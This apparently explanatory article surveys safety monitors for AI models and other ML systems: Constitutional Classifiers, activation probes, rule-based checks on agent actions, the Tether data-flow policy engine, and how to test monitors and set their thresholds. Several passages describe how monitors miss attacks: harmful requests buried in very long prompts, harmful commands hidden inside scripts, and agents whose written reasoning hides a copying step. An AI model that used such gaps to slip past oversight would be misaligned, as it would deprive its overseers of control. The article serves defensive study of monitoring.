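*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. Both are language models trained on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, called the constitution. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

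In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question, because a sentence like "Heat it gently for two hours" is harmless after one question and dangerous after another. This took 50% more computation, so they put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

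The small classifier takes about a third as much computation as the large one, so the cascade takes about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much per exchange as running the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so a large further reduction had to come from making the first stage use less computation.

### Probes on activations the model already computes

A linear probe is a single artificial neuron that takes the language model's internal activations as inputs. It uses 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) instead of ReLU to turn its sum z, called the score, into a probability of harm. For example, activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and a bias of −1 give a score of 1 and a probability of 73%.

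The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or word fragment), while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations. The probe's share of the computation shrinks as models grow, because doubling the width of every layer doubles the probe's computation but roughly quadruples the model's.

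Training the probe is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about nerve cells, and only one goes on to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% during the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is its score. A token with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can give the beginning a low score with almost no penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the single high score doesn't cause an alarm.

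In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. A classifier then checks those, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

| System | Added computation, relative to the first row | Production queries refused | Serious failures that paid testers found |
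|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A serious failure here is an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. With so few failures, the last three rows are too close to rank. The systems also protected different models, and the questions changed between some of the tests.

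The saving in computation is much clearer. If the system in the first row added 23.7% to the computation, like the published 2025 version, the new one adds about 0.8%. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 1%. Most of the drop in refusals didn't come from the cascade or the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

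The final system would send about 55,000 of every million queries to the classifier and refuse 500. Some of those refusals are correct, and nearly all ordinary queries are presumably acceptable, so the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. The miss rate in real use is much harder to measure, because someone would have to search the other 999,500 queries for harm.

### A short request in a very long prompt

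In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to flag prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. These prompts are harder to identify because they can look much like ones from an engineer defending a network. The researchers found that the probes often failed on long prompts.

Suppose a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −2, and a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5. The average is −1.999, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the request. A probe that uses the highest score detects it, but one misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores too high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average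 for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
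| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probes in the first three rows also differ in other details. Overall, the selected probe performs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it misses 26% of attacks that build up over several messages, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

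Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts prompts with a low probe score, flags those with a high one, and sends only those in between, which are uncertain, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

"Error" in these comparisons is a weighted average in which flagging an ordinary request counts ten times as much as missing an attack. That weighting makes sense for a product whose users are nearly all harmless, but a monitor with an overall error of 2.6% can still miss one short attack in twelve. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

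### Rules over what the activations represent

A probe's score doesn't show why it flagged an exchange. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) divide the judgement into smaller parts called cognitive elements, such as "making a threat" or "telling someone to click". For each element, they collect hundreds of short example texts and ask the language model to revise each one while thinking about the element. They then train a classifier to recognise the resulting activations, much as monitors for image networks learn from stored neuron values. During use, the classifier estimates which elements are present at each token.

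An engineer then combines the elements into rules. Their rule against phishing, messages that trick people into giving away access or personal data, tells the system to refuse if

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking for access OR asking for personal information).

The engineer can change this rule without retraining the classifier and can see which elements set off an alarm. However, the rule is exact only with respect to the classifier's outputs, which can be wrong.

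The rule can also raise a false alarm when every output is right. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually count an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a birthday invitation and later asks how to save the file, and the model answers "Click Save". The conversation now meets both conditions of the phishing rule, although the invitation is harmless. Counting only recent elements would avoid this, but it could miss a phishing message that the user assembles over a long conversation.

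### Checking a tool call before it runs

Rules on actions avoid some of this uncertainty because a tool call has a definite name and target. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's banking example, the trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

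The software intercepts the agent's loop just before each action. A check took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task. The size of the language model doesn't affect how long a check takes.

In a test on a simulated household robot, rules written by hand stopped every hazardous task. One rule lets the robot pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. With the rules, the robot completed 54.3% of the safe tasks, down from 58.6%.

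Results for an agent that writes and runs code were less clear. Wang and colleagues say the rules caught over 90% of risky cases. In their detailed counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested fault. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

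A language model, OpenAI's o1, also wrote rules. For the household robot, 96% of the tasks that these rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous tasks. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether. For self-driving cars, one rule limited speed in fog only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop suddenly at any obstacle within five metres. Reliable enforcement didn't correct these faults, because every rule ran exactly as written.

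### Following one upload through a policy engine

Whether an action is harmful may depend on what the agent did earlier. Uploading a status report is harmless unless the agent has just copied confidential data into it. Wang and colleagues' checks on actions use only the current state and the proposed action, so they can miss such harm. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that tracks where data has gone.

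The engine gives every file a label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in order of strictness. It also keeps a label for the agent's context, the text that the language model currently has in view. Three rules are enough for a small example:

- Copying a file gives the copy the label of the original.
- Reading a file changes the context label to the stricter of the file's label and the current context label.
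- The agent may upload a file to an outside site only if both the file and the context are Public, and may send a message only if the context is Public.

Sistla and colleagues use an example in which an inventory is labeled Sensitive and a report is labeled Public. Steps 4 and 5 below extend their example. The labels shown are the ones that apply after each step.

| Step | Agent's action | Report | Context | Verdict |
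|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Public | allowed |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Public | allowed |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Public | blocked |
| 4 | Read the inventory | Sensitive | Sensitive | allowed |
| 5 | Send a message to the outside site | Sensitive | Sensitive | blocked |

Steps 1 and 3 use the same command. The engine distinguishes them by the report's label, which summarizes the history, as the earliest deadline does in the braking monitor. The agent could copy the inventory through fifty temporary files, and the label would carry over to each one. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Cedar and OpenShell, which check each action separately, and with Dogwood, which searches a log of past events and can follow data through only a limited number of copies.

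You often can't tell from a command's text what it will do, especially if it starts a script. Tether therefore runs the command first, then decides whether to let its effects through.

1. Tether runs the upload command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that any changes stay out of the real files.
2. It records the program's system calls, the requests to the operating system to open a file, read it, connect to a site and send data. A local proxy holds back the outgoing data.
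3. It translates the system calls into one abstract action, "upload the report to the outside site". There are eleven kinds of abstract action.
4. The policy engine looks up the labels and applies the rules.
5. If the engine allows the action, Tether forwards the data and keeps the file changes. If not, it discards both.

The labels can make an agent less useful over a long session. None of the eleven actions lowers the context label, so after step 4 the agent can't send any message to the outside site, even a harmless one. Sistla and colleagues say that designers could add an action that lowers labels, but someone would then have to decide when that is safe.

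### What the proof about the engine covers

Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in the proof assistant Lean. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, that nothing can override a required policy, and that a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their tests. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context contains none at the start. Only two of the eleven actions can change the context label: reading a resource and receiving data from a network. The policy allows these only when the data is Sensitive or below. If the context is also Sensitive or below, its new label, the stricter of the two, still isn't Secret. Each allowed action therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of them.

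This proof, like the one for the braking guard, doesn't depend on the network. It holds whether the agent is helpful, confused or hostile, and it doesn't show what the agent is trying to do.

The proof covers sequences of abstract actions. To conclude that no secret enters a real agent's context, an engineer must also assume that Tether translates every relevant system call correctly, that people have labelled the files correctly, and that the operating system, the proxy and other supporting software work. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated chains of file operations, carried them out in many different ways, and checked that the resulting labels and verdicts were correct.

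| What goes wrong | Why the engine allows it |
|---|---|
| Someone labels a salary file Public | The rule allows public files to leave |
| A program moves data in a way the tracing misses | No event reaches the engine |
| The agent hides a flaw in code it may edit | No rule forbids the edit |

In every row the theorem remains true, but the harm still happens.

### How the engine did on recorded tasks

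Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents on two benchmarks. The agents had an ordinary task in every run and a harmful side task in some. For comparison, they applied Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, to the same runs.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 0% (0 of 344) | 4.7% (74 of 1,590) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 8.4% | 9.7% |
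| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 10.8% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same run and missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Giving it the policy reduced its false alarms, but it then applied the rules inconsistently.

The zero in the first row covers only runs made up entirely of actions that Tether can trace. Among the other runs that could be replayed, 28% on one benchmark and 22% on the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file was malicious. Many others used databases or programs that keep running in the background. Tether can block all of these, but would then block the legitimate ones too. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks.

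Of the 74 false alarms, 57 were for actions that the policy does forbid, such as editing a protected file or contacting an undeclared site. The other 17 happened because Tether tracks which files a program opens but not what it does with the contents. For example, a search through the whole disk opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them. Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks its later actions, so it does not miss a real flow of data.

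Tether is slower than a check on the tool call alone because it has to trace system calls. Sistla and colleagues say the tracing slowed their experiments, but they give no figure. They suggest faster tracing tools. Their prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in the tests, so a company would need to add decryption for real sites before the engine could inspect what most programs send.

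Learned monitors could cover part of what the rules leave out. Sistla and colleagues suggest using a trusted classifier to turn the meaning of an edit into an abstract action, such as "add a security flaw", which a rule could block. The guarantee would depend on the classifier, so in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms the agent would be unassuredly guarded.

### Evidence that the monitored model writes

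Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report recommends monitoring this text for unsafe plans. Monitoring it can give an early warning, since a plan may appear in the text before the first harmful action. But the monitored model writes the text, which doesn't have to match what the agent then does. Before step 3 in the example, the agent might write "Now I'll upload the status report". A monitor that checked only this sentence would find nothing wrong, whether the agent was hiding the copy or had forgotten it.

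The same problem affects the AgentSpec response in which the language model re-evaluates its plan. If the model misinterpreted the situation the first time, it may do so again.

In the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf proposes keeping a separate decision record. It would list which policy applied, what evidence the system evaluated, any exception it used and what happened next. Assaraf runs a company that sells monitoring software, so he has a financial interest in the proposal, but it has the advantage that software outside the model would write the record.

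### Logs, reviewers and missing records

A bank that uses agents to accept new clients could log every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing all of this becomes impractical. They recommend logging fewer details and monitoring high-risk uses, such as checking loan applications, more heavily than low-risk ones, such as summarising meetings. They note that network engineers log only a sample of traffic, for example one packet in a thousand.

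Sampling events is enough to estimate how often something happens, but not to check a stateful rule. If the sample omits the copy in step 2, the report is still labelled Public in step 3 and the upload goes ahead. An engineer can delete old log entries once the labels are up to date, but the engine has to process every event that could change a label.

Records held by different companies cause the same difficulty. The bank's agent may use one company's model, another's identity check and a third's credit database. If the agent copies a confidential file inside one of these services, the bank's engine may never receive the event. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format, with built-in privacy protections, for recording which models and tools an agent used and what data it accessed. Agreeing on one will take time, and until then a company can guarantee how data flows only for the activity its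 own records cover.

Alarms also take people's time. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day with Tether's false alarm rate of 4.7%, it gets 470 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 39 hours, or about five people working full time. This work grows with the number of tasks, not the size of the language model. Reviewers also need to know the subject. For example, they have to understand a bank's rules as well as the alarm to decide whether an agent rejected a client for a good reason or discriminated against them.

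Asking a person to approve every action would be worse. Assaraf says requiring approval for every action on a live system made agents nearly useless during incidents, because they couldn't even run routine checks. He now lets agents read approved data automatically, applies tighter checks to reversible changes, and requires approval for irreversible ones.

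## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A learned monitor usually gives each case a score, and an engineer has to choose the threshold score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms, each of which takes a reviewer's time or triggers an unnecessary fallback.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) covers which threats a monitor addresses, how to derive its requirements from safety objectives, and how to evaluate the monitor. An engineer can work through six steps.

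1. Define the failure that the monitor has to catch. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that reading a "30" speed limit as "20" is less serious than reading a stop sign as "30", yet many tests count both simply as errors. The definition also needs a deadline, because an alarm that comes too late for the fallback doesn't help.
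2. Collect examples of the failure, including some from outside the data used to design the system. If the engineer tunes the monitor on fog and blur, the test should include something else, such as a cracked lens.
3. Fix the tolerable false alarm rate. This depends on what happens after an alarm, since a log entry costs much less than an emergency stop.
4. Set the threshold on held-out data, which neither the network nor the monitor has learned from, and measure both error rates on a fresh set.
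5. Test the monitor together with its fallback.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to the network, even if the monitor stays the same.

For step 4, suppose the engineer has the scores of 10,000 acceptable inputs and can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores flags exactly ten of them. Because ten is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The engineer also chose the threshold to fit these particular inputs, so the final measurement needs new inputs.

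### Rare failures and the share of real alarms

Suppose a network processes 10 million inputs and fails on one in 100,000, or 100 in total. The table shows four possible thresholds for a hypothetical monitor.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 1% | 99 | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.70 | 0.5% | 3% | 97 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
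| 0.90 | 0.1% | 5% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.01% | 30% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |

At a threshold of 0.90, both error rates look good, but fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If f is the network's failure rate, m the monitor's miss rate and a its false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a].

There are 99,999 acceptable inputs for every failure, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the failure rate, roughly one in 100,000.

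If the network failed more often, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be real. At a failure rate of 1%, the share would be 91%. On a test set in which half the inputs are failures, it would be 99.9%, so an engineer who relies on that figure will badly overestimate how many alarms are real when the monitor is in use.

Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on the response to an alarm. For a camera that takes ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 100 seconds on average, which is too often for emergency braking. If an alarm only sends the input to a slower second check, as in the cascades for language models, 10,000 extra checks in 10 million inputs add little work. If the second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are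 then real, but the two checks together miss 10% of the failures. This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently.

### How many failures a test needs

A miss rate also needs evidence. If a monitor misses a share m of failures, the probability that it catches n independent failures in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

For m = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A monitor that misses at least 1% of failures would therefore pass a test of 300 failures less than 5% of the time, so a pass supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. To support the same claim, the test needs 473 failures if the monitor misses one of them and 628 if it misses two. To show a miss rate below 0.1% at the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 failures with no misses.

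At one failure per 100,000 inputs, collecting 300 failures naturally takes about 30 million inputs. A car's camera records that many frames in 35 days of continuous driving, but someone then has to find the failures among them. The monitor can't be used to find them, because the test has to count the failures the monitor misses.

The failures also have to be independent. If the network loses sight of one pedestrian for 20 frames, that is closer to one failure than to 20. Pictures of the same runway are also very alike, so Dario and colleagues separated their training and validation images by runway. Their 2,212 test images show only 79 runways, so they provide less evidence than 2,212 independent images would. The policy engine for AI agents missed none of 344 harmful runs. That would support a miss rate below 0.9% if the runs were independent and typical of real use, but the engine's designers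 had refined the policy on benchmark runs.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it hard to demonstrate by testing even a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands. The engineer has to draw tests at random from real operating conditions, reproduce those conditions accurately, and judge every result correctly. Creating failures in a simulator or by adding noise to images is much faster. But 300 artificial failures support a claim only about artificial failures, and real failures on the road may be harder to detect.

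### When the network and the monitor fail together

An undetected failure needs two things to go wrong:

P(undetected failure) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network fails).

If the network fails on one input in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of the failures, one input in 100,000 leads to an undetected failure. If the monitor misses half of the failures that actually occur, the rate is one in 2,000, or 50 times as high. Both miss rates can describe the same monitor, as in this invented example:

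| Light | Share of inputs | Network failure rate | Monitor miss rate | Undetected failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 99% | 0.05% | 1% | 5 |
| Dusk | 1% | 5% | 99% | 495 |

The network fails on about one input in 1,000 overall. An engineer who collects test failures only during the day finds that the monitor misses 1% of them, but half of the failures in deployment happen at dusk, when the monitor catches almost none.

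Shared training data can cause this pattern. If the training images include few people at dusk, the network may learn to treat a dark figure as background, and a monitor trained on the same images may learn to treat such scenes as normal. A monitor that reads the network's neurons has the further weakness of depending on the network's internal representation of the scene. Shared sensors are another cause. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the network and predicts the safety risk of its output. Such a monitor may learn which scenes the network handles badly, but if glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, the pedestrian is missing from both inputs.

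In the runway experiment, the box monitor caught a smaller share of errors as noise made the network less accurate. Light noise raised the network's error rate from 20% to 32% and lowered the share of errors that the monitor caught from 20% to 12%. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60% of images and the monitor caught 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's close tie to the network, which makes the monitor sensitive to the same disturbances.

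Their three monitors were much less likely to miss the same errors. On undamaged images, all three missed 52% of the errors, close to the 49% expected if their misses had been independent. One monitor used the aircraft's position, one the image and one the network's neurons, which probably explains the small overlap. The result is encouraging for combining monitors.

Different sensors don't help if the system combines them badly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object and a bicycle, and because the classification kept changing, it never established her path. Newer cars combine their sensors better, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way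 to assure the result. They think tests can reveal signs that two components fail together, but can support at most modest confidence that they don't.

An engineer can at least measure the miss rate on the network's own errors and report it separately for dusk, rain and other conditions, because a monitor with an overall miss rate of 1% may still miss nearly all the errors in one condition.

### How retraining the network changes the monitor

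Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that a monitor's miss rate depends on which hazards the network creates. They therefore call it an "illusory" solution to measure the miss rate once and multiply it by the failure rate of each new version of the network.

They tested the idea on a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a monitor that had its own lidar and could apply the emergency brake. They saved the network at several stages of training and drove each version through the same scenarios without the monitor. Then they replayed the recorded trips with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash, and counted how many crashes the monitor prevented. Without an exact replay, an early false alarm could slow the car down and keep it from ever meeting the hazard.

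Terrosi and colleagues found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the network safer by itself and the car as a whole less safe. Invented numbers show how:

| Version of the network | Crashes without the monitor, per million km | Crashes the monitor prevents | Crashes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After training | 40 | 30 | 10 |

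Training has removed 60 crashes, most of which the monitor could easily have prevented, such as driving slowly into a parked car. A larger share of the remaining crashes are ones the monitor can't prevent, such as hitting a cyclist who appears too late for it to brake. So the monitor's miss rate has risen from 5% to 25%, although the monitor hasn't changed.

The study used a primitive vehicle and a network early in training, so it shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. That possibility still limits one promised benefit of runtime assurance, that engineers can upgrade the network without repeating much of the safety work. The benefit holds if the guard has a proof that covers whatever the network does, but if the safety argument relies on a measured miss rate, engineers need to measure that rate again for each new version of the network.

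### From detection scores to accidents

Common detection scores leave out much of what matters to the whole system. If one input in 100,000 causes a failure, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate. The AUROC avoids that problem, but it averages over all thresholds, including many with unacceptably high false alarm rates. It also gives an undetected pedestrian on the pavement the same weight as one in front of the car.

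Guerin and colleagues propose measuring the system with and without its monitor. Let S be the average safety score of the system and M the average score for its mission, such as making progress along a route. They define three quantities:

- Safety gain = S(network with monitor) − S(network alone)
- Residual hazard = S(perfect network) − S(network with monitor)
- Availability cost = M(network alone) − M(network with monitor)

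The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network alone. The engineer has to decide how to score safety and the mission, which makes assumptions such as "all errors are equally dangerous" explicit.

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A neural network detects pedestrians, and the car stops if one is in its path. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detected object appears more suddenly than is plausible. They ran 53 simulations with smoke, rain, sun flare and other disturbances in the images, and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

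| Quantity | Errors in single frames | Accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the network's errors when tested frame by frame, with a false alarm rate of 9%. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Availability fell this much mainly because a false alarm stops the car for the rest of the simulation. A false alarm in an early frame counts as one error in the frame-by-frame test but makes the car miss nearly the whole drive.

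The accident figures come from only about eight crashes, four of which the monitor prevented, so the true share could be far from half. The simulated car also stops instantly, so a real one would probably avoid fewer collisions. The experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate for real cars, but it shows how much a monitor's detection score can differ from the share of crashes it prevents.

Unnecessary fallbacks can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network marks possible landing zones, and a monitor examines each one at higher resolution and rejects it if it contains a road or a building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the study counted only unsafe zones, but about a third when it compared where the drone actually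 landed. Rejecting a good zone may leave the drone without a safe alternative, so in some cases the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system between a car's main and emergency systems to reduce the number of emergency stops. In their example, the main system identifies a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unknown obstacle and would brake hard. The safety system, which also treats the box as an unknown obstacle, could change lanes earlier and make the emergency stop unnecessary. Testing the emergency system alone wouldn't show this benefit, which depends on how often the other systems let the car reach the point of braking.

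### Late alarms, drift and silent monitors

The system-level test also has to count late alarms as misses. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 failures, but 15 of those alarms come too late for braking to help. Counting the late alarms as misses raises the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 20%.

Some ways of reducing false alarms also delay the monitor's response. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% per frame could wait for three alarms in a row before it acts. If frames were independent, this would reduce the false alarm rate to one in a million. The real reduction is smaller, because glare or a dirty lens usually affects many frames in a row. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third alarm delays every response by 0.2 seconds.

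After deployment, conditions drift away from test conditions. Engineers can easily detect a change in the alarm rate, such as a jump from 10 flagged inputs in 10,000 to 40. A rise in the miss rate is much harder to detect. With one failure per 100,000 inputs and a miss rate of 5%, there is one missed failure in every 2 million inputs, so a random sample of accepted inputs will almost never contain one. Engineers learn about most missed failures from accidents, near misses and complaints, if at all.

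Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend storing the system's records so that engineers can study missed failures, and recalibrating the monitor at regular intervals. But recalibration can make the monitor less sensitive just as failures become more common. For example, if autumn fog makes the network fail more often, the alarm rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and an engineer might raise the threshold to bring it back to 0.1%. Before changing the threshold, someone should label a sample of the flagged inputs to find out whether the network was wrong on them.

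The monitor can also fail because of an ordinary software fault, so it needs its own tests, as Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so it can look the same as a working monitor that has detected no problems. To distinguish the two, the monitor can send a regular signal, and the system can switch to its fallback when the signal stops. Engineers can also feed the monitor a known failure from time to time to check that it raises an alarm. They should test the whole system with a frozen camera image, a disconnected sensor and an overloaded processor. Even short outages add to the miss rate. If a monitor that misses 1% of failures is also out of action 1% of the time, it misses about 2% in total, and more if the outages tend to coincide with failures of the network.

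### Attackers and filters that cannot work

The sample-size calculation assumes that failures occur at random. An attacker looks for an input that gets past the monitor and can then reuse it, so a low miss rate on past attacks doesn't limit how often the next attack will succeed.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can solve this problem. The first proof covers filters that check prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof allows the filter's designers to try prompts on the model beforehand, but assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's architecture and weights during use.

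The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to set but take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve. If the model and the attacker share a secret, a weaker assumption is enough, and the result covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model.

A second theorem concerns filters that check outputs. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem matters only where harm is hard to judge, because, according to the paper, building a filter is trivial when a program can easily tell whether an output is harmful.

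These theorems show that such models exist, but not that any company's model is one of them. The paper acknowledges that the models in its proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argues that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This history is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but it isn't evidence about a particular classifier's miss rate.

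Passing a test therefore can't guarantee that an external filter will stop every attacker, however many attacks the test includes. The theorems don't directly cover probes, because probes read the model's internal activations, but they don't show that probes are safe either. The theorems also allow for narrow rules on actions. For example, a program can block every upload of a file labelled Secret without working out what the prompt was meant to achieve.
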